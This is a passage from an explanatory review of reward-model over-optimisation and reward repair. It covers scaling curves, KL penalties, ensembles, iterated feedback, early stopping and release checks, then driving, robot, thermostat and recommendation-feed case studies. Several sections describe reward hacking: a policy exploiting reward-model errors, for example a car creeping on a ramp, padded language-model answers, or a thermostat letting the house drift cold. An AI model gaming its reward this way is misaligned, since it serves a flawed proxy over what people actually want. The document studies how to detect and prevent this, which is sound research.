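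With longer training, the traffic and epidemic policies performed as well as before or better, but the insulin policy eventually got worse because training over-optimised the corrected reward. The researchers recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as in the repair rounds. This is easy to follow, but they could detect the insulin policy's decline only because they could score it with the true reward.

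## Retraining on the corrected reward and checking the result

Retraining on a corrected reward risks over-optimisation, as happened with the insulin policy. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people judged. Training changes the policy's behaviour and reinforces whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

Suppose people have compared clips of cars merging onto a highway with clips of cars standing still on the ramp, and the correction term now lowers the reward for standing still. A car that creeps along the ramp at walking pace blocks it almost as much, but nobody has judged a clip of that, so no human judgment directly constrains the neural network's correction for creeping. If that correction is close to zero, the retrained car may creep along the ramp instead of merging.

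In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a similar example from language models. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training then makes answers much longer than is useful. They had seen this happen in other experiments.

Random errors in the scores do less harm. Suppose each score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, both follow a bell curve, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality. Then quality rises, on average, by 80% of any rise in the score. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the link between the two weakens as the behaviour changes.

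### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues set out to measure when that happens. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model on each small model's scores and used the large reward model to grade the results.

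They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each policy had moved from its starting policy. Each answer the new policy gives has a probability under the new policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average, over these answers, of the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

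With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the results of reinforcement learning:

true reward = d(α − β ln d)

The true reward here is the judge's score, measured from the starting policy's level. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly it fades. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve gives:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
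| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Quality peaks at d = 2.7 and falls back to its starting level at d = 7.4. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a team that watched only that score would miss the decline.

Larger reward models had about the same α and a smaller β. In our example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, because with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance on new pairs. That threshold is for language models, and simulated robots have learned from far fewer comparisons. Having four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but training on the same ones four times instead of once made no difference.

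Gao and colleagues found that a policy five times as large reached its peak at almost the same distance, but they tried only two sizes. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, larger networks often did more damage.

Since the judge was itself a model, the curve leaves out a further gap between what people choose and what they want.

### How many comparisons a given distance needs

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes, sometimes within the first pass through the training data.

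Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence the team allows. The logarithm appears because training on comparisons resembles picking the best of a random sample, and the best improves very slowly as the sample grows. For example, the tallest of a thousand random people is only a little taller than the tallest of a hundred.

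The rule implies that K should grow in proportion to ln M. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles ln M, so the team could allow twice the KL divergence, but the best achievable gain would rise by only about 40%.

To test the rule, the researchers had a judge with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. A curve of this form explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. With the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted ready-made answers and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing with reinforcement learning and human judges.

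### Penalising distance from the reference policy

The usual safeguard builds the distance into the reward:

training reward = learned reward − w × ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy)

On average, the subtracted part equals w times the KL divergence, so a larger w keeps the new policy closer to the reference policy.

This penalty takes little compute, but it may do less than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that changing its strength affected how far the policy moved from its starting point but not how well it performed at a given distance, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training sooner. They caution that this result could depend on their other training settings.

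A strong penalty can also prevent real improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using a small AI judge to choose between pairs of stories during training and a larger one to rate the results. They tried five strengths of a similar restraint. The weakest produced the highest peak rating, 1,122 on the Elo scale used in chess, and the strongest produced the lowest, 357. This result holds only for the training lengths they tried, since a weakly restrained policy may decline later in training.

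When the reference policy is poor, a team might replace it with the latest policy after each round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with two of the alternatives to reward repair and found no substantial improvement.

### Combining several reward models

A team that trains an ensemble, or several copies of a reward model, to choose which questions to ask can also combine the copies' scores into a reward. These scores tend to differ most for unfamiliar behaviour.

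Suppose three reward models give the creeping car scores of 9, 2 and 1, and all give an ordinary merge a 3. A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to creep, as would one trained on the average, which is 4 for creeping and 3 for merging. A policy trained on the lowest score would learn to merge, because creeping gets a 1 and merging gets a 3. Using the lowest score is more cautious, but it may also give a low score to good behaviour nobody has seen before.

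*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that averaging five reward models was enough to prevent retraining failures in a toy world with two rooms. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little data from the outer room, and single reward models sometimes wrongly gave high scores there. Some new policies trained on a single model earned almost no true reward. Every new policy trained on the average did at least as well as the policy that had produced the comparisons.

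The evidence from language models is weaker. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) averaged reward models from successive rounds of training, but this was not clearly better than using the newest model alone. Making the reward models about twice as large considerably improved both the average score and the lowest score.

Each extra model adds computation because it must score everything the policy does during training. Merging the models' parameters into a single model avoids this extra computation, and in the same study it worked about as well as averaging their scores. Neither approach removes a mistake that all the models share, such as one that arises because no clip showed the ramp.

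### Collecting fresh judgements

People can instead judge the new policy's behaviour, which gives the reward model data where it had none. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true reward by β × d × ln k. In our example, four rounds would raise the peak from 1.36 to about 5.4, because each round would repeat the gain of the first. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

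Wolf and colleagues trained a language model with 410 million parameters over four rounds and scored it with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Later rounds brought smaller gains. In the first round, the scores collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high KL divergence, but some over-optimisation remained with every method.

The reward model's training data and each round's starting policy mattered most. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample. Starting each round from the original policy was safer than starting from the latest one. Policies that continued from the previous round never recovered after over-optimising a second time. Blending the latest policy with earlier ones worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

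Restarting throws away earlier training, and training the reward model takes longer as the comparisons accumulate. With human judges, the largest cost would probably be paying for new judgements in every round.

### Stopping early

Stopping training at the peak saves computation, but a team has to know where the peak is. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a policy's stories peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. Another policy, which had learned from the same kind of judge before any specialised training, ended at 542. A team comparing only the final stories would have thought the specialised training was a waste, although it had produced the higher peak.

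A stopping point found with one policy may not suit another. With the same judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 320 training steps and an 8-billion-parameter policy after about 130. A team that used the smaller policy's stopping point for both would have trained the larger one past its peak.

If no true reward is available, the team can save a copy of the policy at regular intervals and ask people to compare each copy with the reference policy. Ten copies with 100 comparisons each would require 1,000 judgements. Part of the winning copy's lead will be due to luck, so its score in these comparisons will overstate how good it is.

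### Whether test accuracy predicts the result

Checking the reward model before training any policy would save compute. The usual check is test accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which the reward model picks the same winner as the judge. Recent work suggests that high accuracy helps but does not guarantee a good policy.

Raychev and colleagues compared small judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story with judges that answered at once. The reasoning judges had higher test accuracy at every size, but the quick judges trained policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. Accuracy was also a poor guide to policy quality within a single judge's training, where an early version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

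The ratings came from a larger judge that also answered immediately, so it may have shared the quick judges' preferences. The researchers also tried a different AI judge on 80 pairs of stories. It preferred the stories from the quick judges' policies in 42 of them, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) offers one explanation for such results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order may be perfect, but the gaps are too small to change the policy quickly. The paper proves that training is slow when the reward variance, the spread of scores across the policy's own answers, is low.

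The main experiment used several reward models to train a language model and another reward model to judge it. The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training prompts, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on answers from other sources | −0.51 |
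| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Reward variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative numbers do not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a handful of reward models and the researchers had built one to be perfectly accurate with very low variance. The policy trained on that model improved slowly, as they expected. With longer training, policies trained on inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner, and some got worse. The reward models most likely to cause reward hacking were accurate on other answers but not on the policy's own, so a team should measure accuracy on what its own policy does.

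The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for every language model. Scores from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test that ranks reward models by accuracy, are a good guide when a system only has to pick the best of several finished answers. For reinforcement learning, the paper calls high accuracy necessary but not sufficient, and advises teams to copy the top-scoring model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

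*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model whose test error looks low can still produce a bad policy, mainly because training moves the policy away from the data on which the team measured the error. The paper also proves that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy.

### Training a second policy from scratch

A policy can behave well even though its reward is wrong. During reward learning, the policy and the reward change together, and the policy may never reach the situations where the reward is faulty. A new policy may reach them because it starts from random behaviour and explores differently.

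McKinney and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated running robot, using a program in place of human judges. They trained a policy and a reward model together, then froze the reward model and trained new policies on it. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. The first policy performed better with more training, but the new policies performed worse.

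Their explanation is that a well-trained policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns to tell good running from very good running but gets few examples of the stumbling that every new policy starts with. The effect did not appear in the two-room world, so it may depend on the task. The finding suggests keeping some clips of early, clumsy behaviour in the comparisons, even though they reveal little about the latest policy.

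The repaired rewards for the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks passed this test at the usual training length. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that a team could skip the test if it will only use the policy it already has. But most teams eventually change their network or training method, and then they need a reward that can train a policy from scratch.

### Deciding whether to release the new policy

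These results suggest three checks before release. None of the studies deployed a policy, so the last two steps in the table come from general engineering practice.

| Step | Highway example | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | People compare drives by the new policy and the one in use | They do not clearly prefer the new policy |
| A measure kept out of training | Journey time, including the wait on the ramp | Journeys get longer |
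| A second policy | The team trains again from a new random start | The second policy drives noticeably worse |
| Staged release | The new policy runs one ramp, then five, then all of them | A stage misses its target |
| Rollback | The old policy stays ready to take over | Conditions cross a limit set in advance |

The new comparisons should come from people whose answers did not go into the reward, and the team needs enough comparisons to detect a preference. If people split evenly, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 80 comparisons and about five with 400, so even 400 would only just distinguish a policy that people prefer 55% of the time from an even split. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding safety tests, inputs designed to make the system fail, and a check on calibration. Calibration means that when the reward model gives a clip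 an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer it about 80% of the time.

Judges also need to see many examples of the new behaviour together. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. Someone comparing two stories at a time could easily miss the repetition.

The operational measure is useful only while the team keeps it out of training. If the team uses journey times to set the strength of a penalty or to choose which copy of the policy to keep, journey time becomes another proxy, and a good result on it is weaker evidence. A team that has already used it this way needs another measure, such as complaints from drivers.

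At first, the new policy can receive live traffic data and record what it would do while the old policy stays in control, which poses no risk to drivers. This exposes obvious mistakes but doesn't show how other drivers would respond, so the next stage has to be a small live trial. Running the new policy on randomly chosen days keeps weather and holidays from distorting the comparison. Companies can also choose at random which users get a new policy, as in Meta's live test of a recommendation feed.

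The length of each stage depends on how rare the worst outcomes are. If 3,000 merges pass without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 merges without a crash.

The team should write down the conditions for rolling back before the release, when nobody has a reason to defend the new policy. On the highway, these might be a 5% rise in journey times over a week, or any automated car standing on a clear ramp for more than ten seconds. The team should also roll back if the learned reward rises while journey times worsen, because that is the pattern of over-optimisation. Teams that retrain their products frequently, as Cursor does with its coding assistant, need such conditions for every release.

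After a rollback, the failed drives are useful because they show behaviour that the reward model scored wrongly. The team can ask people to compare them with better drives and add the answers to the existing comparison data. The results from Wolf and colleagues suggest that the team should then discard the failed policy and retrain from the original one.

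## Corrections tried on cars, robots and buildings

The best evidence for reward repair comes from simulators in which a program gave the feedback. Studies of cars, robots and buildings have used more feedback from real people, but seldom to train a machine that anyone was using. The driving policies planned paths through recorded scenes, a physical robot arm ran policies trained on feedback from a simulated judge, and most of the heating and cooling took place in simulated buildings. In several of these studies, the feedback was not used to train a reward.

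### How people score a planned path

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of recordings that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, released for testing systems that plan a car's path directly from camera images. The 4,021 recordings last 20 seconds each and show rare events, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. In one search of 6.4 million miles of driving, about 0.03% of the distance was unusual enough to qualify.

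People scored possible paths through these scenes in four steps:

1. A rater finds the moment at which the car has to make a decision, such as whether to brake or steer around an obstacle.
2. A program generates up to 64 paths that the car could take over the next five seconds and picks out a small set, usually fewer than 12, that differ in speed and direction.
3. Raters choose three of these, including at least one that they consider good driving.
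4. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.

A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible, and the best of the three always meets that threshold. According to the paper, raters deduct two points for a collision, the same as for a slow reaction, though they can deduct more when a path has several faults. Older driving rewards also penalized crashes too lightly.

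A system under test then plans its own path from the same moment. A program compares this path with the three rated ones after three seconds and again after five, and calculates the rater feedback score. Each rated path contributes

score = rating × 0.1^e

where e is zero if the planned path is close enough to the rated one. At 40 km/h or more, close enough means within 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. These allowances shrink at lower speeds, to half at walking pace. Outside them, the program divides each error by its allowance, takes the larger result and subtracts 1 to get e. It keeps the best of the three scores at each time, averages the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4. Waymo ranks systems by their average over 11 types of scene.

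Suppose raters gave 10 points to a path that changes lanes to avoid a box. A system plans the same manoeuvre and is half a metre to the side of the rated path after three seconds, so it scores 10 at that point. After five seconds it is 2.16 metres to the side, or 1.2 times the allowance, so e is 0.2 and the score is 6.3. If the other two rated paths are far away, the system's final score is about 8.2.

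Very different paths can get the minimum score of 4. A path unlike any of the rated ones gets it even if it is harmless, and so does one that exactly follows a path rated 2. In one scene in the paper, the raters had scored staying in lane and changing lanes, and a system that drove fast between the two got the minimum.

### Why closeness to the recorded drive is a poor substitute

Most tests of this kind measure path error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the car took. This is a convenient proxy reward because every recording includes a path to compare against, but there is often more than one good way to drive. If the recorded car passed a fallen scooter on the left, a plan to pass it on the right would have a large path error, even if raters would give it 10 points. A plan that followed the recorded route would have a small path error, even if it braked slightly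 too late.

Xu and colleagues compared the two measures across 19 systems submitted to Waymo and found that they agreed only loosely. WayNet had one of the smallest path errors but a lower rater feedback score than most of the other systems. HMVLM had one of the highest rater scores despite a larger path error than many systems. This is partly because the rater score stops rising once a path is within the allowance, while path error keeps falling as the path gets closer to the recorded one.

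The researchers also checked that the rater score rises with changes that should improve a system. They took a simple driving model and added training on rare scenes, then cameras facing in every direction, then several attempts at each scene. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22, then 7.30, then 7.39. This is a modest check, since the researchers chose changes they already expected to work, but it roughly indicates how much improvement a tenth of a point represents.

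### Training on the rater score

Three of the submitted systems start from Qwen2.5 models, which can interpret images and text. All three describe their reasoning in words before planning a path. Two of them then use a form of reinforcement learning that generates several paths for each scene and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

| System | Reward | Driving data | Rater score |
|---|---|---|---|
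| AutoVLA | Low path error | Waymo's and two other datasets | 7.56 |
| HMVLM | No reinforcement learning | Waymo's only | 7.74 |
| Poutine | Rater feedback score | Waymo's and one other dataset | 7.99 |

Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning helped Poutine far more than it helped AutoVLA, and they attribute this mainly to Poutine's reward. That is plausible, and the final gap of 0.43 is large compared with the improvements in the earlier check. But the two systems also learned from different driving data and different written explanations of the scenes. These other differences clearly matter, because HMVLM beat AutoVLA without reinforcement learning. A fair test would be to train one system twice, changing only the reward.

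Poutine shows how ratings can correct a reward without a reward model. A fixed formula uses the ratings to score any new path in a rated scene. The formula can't score paths in a scene that nobody has rated, whereas a reward model could at least make a prediction. Waymo has released ratings for only 479 scenes and keeps the ratings for the test scenes hidden.

Scores have since risen a little. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) lists the best published results on the hidden test. The paper's own system leads with 8.135, followed by DriveMA-4B with 8.079, and Poutine is now fifth. Among the systems compared in *NativeDrive* (2026), the best result without reinforcement learning is 7.86. Waymo is not running a formal competition in 2026 but still ranks new entries, according to its *Challenges* page.

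Human ratings account for only a small part of the leading score. Seo and Joa left an existing driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, unchanged. They used the ratings for 120 scenes to train a small controller that sets how strongly the model's written reasoning influences the path it plans. On 358 other scenes, the controller raised the score from 8.24 to 8.30.

### What recorded scenes leave out

In all of these tests, the recording continues the same way whatever the system plans. Even if a planned path would have forced another car to brake, that car doesn't brake in the recording. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such tests cannot measure how small errors build up or whether a car can recover from them, and treats the scores as supporting evidence only. Xu and colleagues accepted this limitation because simulating realistic camera images for every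 possible path would have taken too much computing.

Seo and Joa ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from real drives, with and without its written reasoning, and the two kinds of test disagreed. When the model only had to plan paths for fixed scenes, removing the reasoning reduced the path error by 3.3%. When it drove in the simulator, removing the reasoning reduced the number of scenes it completed safely from 252 to 243 out of 300 and raised at-fault collisions from 13 to 21. Each scene ran only once, so chance could explain these differences, but a team that looked only at path error would have chosen the version that seems to crash more.

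### An AI judge for driving

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, wanted more comparisons than human raters can supply. They started with a model that had learned to predict traffic by imitating recorded driving, and had it propose 12 paths for each scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, received recent camera views and a map of each path. It described the scene and its hazards, then picked the best path. Each choice supplied 11 comparisons, one between the chosen path and each of the others.

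The researchers used these comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy without a reward model. For each comparison, DPO makes the preferred path more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting policy. They combined this with ordinary imitation of the path human raters had scored highest.

| Training | Rater score | Path error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
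| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| AI comparisons only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated human choice | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, then human comparisons | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation, then AI comparisons | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from imitating the raters' top choice, before the AI judge was used. The AI comparisons then helped more than human ones, but each scene had 11 AI comparisons and only three human ones, so the study does not show whether the AI judge was better or merely supplied more comparisons. The paths the AI judge picked were only slightly better than those the model considered most likely, with average scores of 7.30 and 7.23.

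These results also come from recorded scenes. They are not comparable with scores on Waymo's public leaderboard, because the model was trained on Waymo's internal data and received road and traffic light information that other entrants did not have.

### Training a car to drive more assertively

Some feedback concerns driving style, on which people reasonably differ. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a planner called TrajHF to drive in a style they call aggressive. For example, it might overtake a cyclist using the oncoming lane when the original planner would stay behind. Several of the researchers worked at the carmaker Li Auto, which supplied the driving recordings.

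Researchers building a dataset of driving styles first asked people to label the styles by hand, but this was too slow. Records of drivers taking over from the car were a better way to find useful scenes, since a driver often takes over because the car is too cautious or too bold. Other researchers have turned takeovers into comparisons, but this team used them only to find scenes where style matters. The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

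TrajHF gives a planned path a higher reward the closer it comes to the path the aggressive human driver took. Despite the paper's title, this reward is not learned from people's preferences. The planner generates eight paths for each scene, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. An extra term in the training objective keeps the planner close to its original behaviour.

The researchers collected human preferences at the end, when five professional annotators compared planners without knowing which was which. The annotators judged TrajHF at least as good as the original planner in 75% of comparisons, versus 65% for a planner trained only to imitate the same aggressive drives. Both figures count ties as successes and come from 199 scenes that the researchers had picked because the original planner strayed from the desired style, so the advantage in everyday driving is probably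 smaller.

In ordinary scenes, TrajHF's average path error was 13% lower than the original planner's, while the imitation-only planner's was 18% higher. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed the driving style with less harm to ordinary driving than imitation alone did. It also made the planner's proposals less varied.

Li and colleagues used human judges because path error does not show whether a car overtook, yet their reward is a form of path error. A reward based on comparisons might have captured the style more directly. The annotators were asked only which planner better matched the aggressive style, and a passenger or the cyclist might have chosen differently.

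### A bounded correction for robots

For robots, the method most similar to reward repair is the one in *Residual Reward Models*. Like reward repair, it uses comparisons to train a neural network that corrects an existing reward, called the prior, but it keeps the learned offset between −1 and 1 at each step. The prior can be a handwritten formula, code written by a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. The researchers rescale the prior to a standard deviation of 1 so that the offset is neither too small to matter nor large enough to overwhelm the prior.

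The bound lets the offset change each step's reward by at most 1, so the offset can reverse the order of two steps only if their prior rewards differ by less than 2. If standing still on a highway ramp earned three standard deviations more than merging at each step, no number of comparisons could correct the order. Reward repair can make larger corrections because its penalties weaken as people give more answers. But if the prior is only slightly wrong, a firm bound is a simple protection against a few bad answers.

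The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks, such as pressing a button, opening a door and walking on four legs. A program supplied the judgements. With any of the three kinds of prior, the method generally learned faster than PEBBLE, an established method that learns a whole reward from comparisons. Rewards written by a language model worked best for the robot arms, but a handwritten reward led to faster learning for walking.

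The prior helped most when feedback was scarce or unreliable. The standard schedule provided 5,000 comparisons over 500,000 training steps. With 5 comparisons per batch instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the method with a handwritten or machine-written prior still succeeded at least 85% of the time. In the button task, with 10% of the answers wrong, a handwritten prior plus an offset succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 16% for another method that learned the whole reward. With 15% wrong, the success rates were 46% and 2%.

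The method even worked when the researchers reversed the sign of the prior, so that it penalised progress. The network that calculates the offset also receives the prior's value as an input, so it could learn that lower values were better. Random priors also did little harm. Reward repair did much worse with a random proxy in the simulated garden, but the tasks and the numbers of comparisons differed too much for this to be good evidence of which method is better.

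### From the simulator to a physical arm

Real people judged only one of the robot tasks, opening a window in a simulator. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons in total, 20 after every 10,000 training steps, and could see each clip's true return. The method with a handwritten prior learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE.

The researchers also ran policies on a physical robot arm, a Franka Panda. They trained these policies in a simulator with computer-generated comparisons and transferred them to the arm without further training. Cameras tracked a block using printed markers. The table gives success rates on the physical arm, averaged over five training runs with 20 attempts each.

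| Task | Simulated training steps | Whole reward learned | Prior plus offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a block | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push a block | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a block and move it | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up a block and move it | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

On the two easier tasks, the prior mainly saved training time. On the hardest one, training succeeded only with the prior, even though the prior rewarded the arm only for moving its hand towards the block and the rewards for lifting and carrying had to come from comparisons. These are good results for transfer from simulator to machine, but they are not evidence about human feedback on a physical robot, because no human judgement went into any of the policies the arm ran.

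The difference between feedback from people who use a machine and feedback from people who watch it on video matters most for machines that people touch. Someone who wears a powered leg brace or takes an object from a robot's hand can feel a jolt or a tight grip that a video does not show. Their feedback could correct faults that volunteers at a screen would miss, but it would be slower to collect, and each bad policy could hurt someone.

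### Thermostat overrides as feedback

Heating and cooling systems have an advantage over cars and robots, because the people inside a building already give feedback whenever they adjust the thermostat. Designers usually ignore this feedback and write comfort into the reward as a formula, such as a penalty for every degree above or below 22°C. That formula is a proxy for comfort, since people prefer different temperatures.

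Liang, de Nijs and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, replaced the formula with a count of overrides. Every 15 minutes, their system decides whether to run the heating or cooling. Its reward is

reward = −(β × discomfort + (1 − β) × electricity cost)

where β sets the importance of comfort. When someone overrides the system, the discomfort term adds a penalty for each earlier override in the past four hours. Recent ones count for more. An earlier override adds 1.43 if it happened an hour ago but only 0.60 if it happened three hours ago. If someone is at home and does not intervene, the system gets a small bonus.

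As written, this formula does not penalize an override that follows four hours without one. A system could let the house get cold every evening with almost no penalty, as long as the occupants turned on the heating only once each evening. Adding a fixed penalty for every override would prevent this.

The building and the overrides were simulated, but the occupancy records came from a real household, and the weather and electricity prices from Melbourne. The simulated occupants wanted 22°C. At 23.5°C they had a 25% chance of objecting in any 15-minute period, and at 25°C they always objected if the system was not already cooling the house. The test therefore still used a fixed comfort formula, but in the simulated occupants instead of the reward.

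| Controller | Occupied time more than 3°C from 22°C | Average distance from 22°C |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from overrides | 10.24% | 1.82°C |
| Ordinary thermostat, on when people are home | 3.13% | 0.49°C |
| Planner with perfect forecasts | 0% | 1.60°C |

Liang and colleagues report that their system cut energy costs compared with the ordinary thermostat while maintaining or improving comfort, but the temperatures do not support the claim about comfort. The savings seem to have come partly from letting the house drift further from the temperature people wanted. However, the figures for their system average over several values of β, including some that put cost well ahead of comfort, so a setting that favoured comfort might do better.

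Overrides also depend on how willing people are to complain. In one test, the researchers lowered the chance that an uncomfortable occupant would intervene to as little as 50%. The total cost fell slightly because fewer overrides meant a lower discomfort penalty, but the house was no more comfortable. People in a real office may not want to argue over a shared thermostat, so a system trained this way could easily treat them as comfortable just because they don't override it.

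### Comfort votes as feedback

Asking people directly avoids some of that problem. In *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (Tekler, Lei and colleagues, 2023), 58 people each spent a day in a test room in Singapore while the temperature varied between 24°C and 28°C. Several times an hour, they reported on a watch or in an online survey whether they wanted the room cooler, warmer or unchanged. The researchers used the 1,563 answers to train a model to predict each person's answer at a given temperature.

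A fixed rule then set the thermostat to the highest temperature that the most people were likely to agree on, since a warmer room needs less cooling. The votes trained a comfort model, but the system used no reward or reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the rule in a simulated copy of the room and compared it with keeping the room at a constant 27°C with fans running.

When the comfort model learned from every available vote, the rule used 3.5% less cooling energy over a year. When the system asked only for votes on which several versions of the model disagreed, the saving rose to 4.6%, with 31% fewer votes. The extra saving came from warmer settings in the first few weeks. By the sixth week, both approaches had settled at 27.9°C, almost the warmest temperature the participants had experienced.

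Tekler and colleagues' model predicted that 98.3% of people would be comfortable with the selected votes and 99.5% with all of them. Because these figures are the model's own predictions, they would not reveal its mistakes. The study did not ask people in a room controlled by the system how comfortable they were.

Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used thermal preference votes to build a reward. They trained a separate model for each person in an existing public dataset to predict that person's vote from heart rate, skin temperature and the weather. The reward was mainly the predicted chance that the person wanted no change, with penalties for unnecessary or erratic adjustments.

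The researchers compared three learning methods. The simplest, which accounts for only the immediate effect of each adjustment, achieved the highest predicted comfort. Accounting for later effects brought little benefit, perhaps because the test environment was so simple. The dataset had no indoor temperatures or thermostat settings, so the researchers had to assume how an adjustment would affect a person, and they could not measure energy use. As in the Singapore study, the system's success was measured with the same model that guided it.

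Some evidence comes from working equipment, but it does not involve reinforcement learning. Tekler and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Jazizadeh and others, who learned each occupant's preferred temperature and adjusted the setting through the building's management system. Daily airflow was 39% lower than with fixed settings, and occupants were significantly more satisfied.

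## Corrections in recommendation feeds

Recommendation feeds provide judgements from people using a working system and allow live tests on very large numbers of them, both of which the studies of cars, robots and buildings mostly lacked. But the company that runs a feed also chooses the survey question and decides which changes to keep, so it can follow users' answers and still optimise the feed for a goal they do not share.

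### Why clicks and watch time are proxies

In a large feed, one set of programs picks out candidate videos or posts, and a ranking model then predicts how the user would respond to each. A formula combines these predictions into a score, and the items with the highest scores appear first. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

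Clicks and watch time are attractive as rewards because users supply them constantly with no extra effort, but misleading titles also get clicks, and people sometimes watch a video to the end and regret it. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, compared more than two million survey ratings from a commercial platform with how much of each item the user had finished. Users who finished more of an item generally rated it higher, but those who finished the same share gave very different ratings, a difference that a reward based on watch time would miss.

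### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described how it uses survey answers to correct the ranking of Reels, the short videos on Facebook:

1. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks about a video the person has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. It weights the answers to correct for who received the survey and who replied.
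3. A small model learns to predict a simplified, two-way version of the answer. Its inputs include the predictions that the main ranking model already makes.
4. The small model's prediction becomes one more input to the formula that sets the final order. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down.

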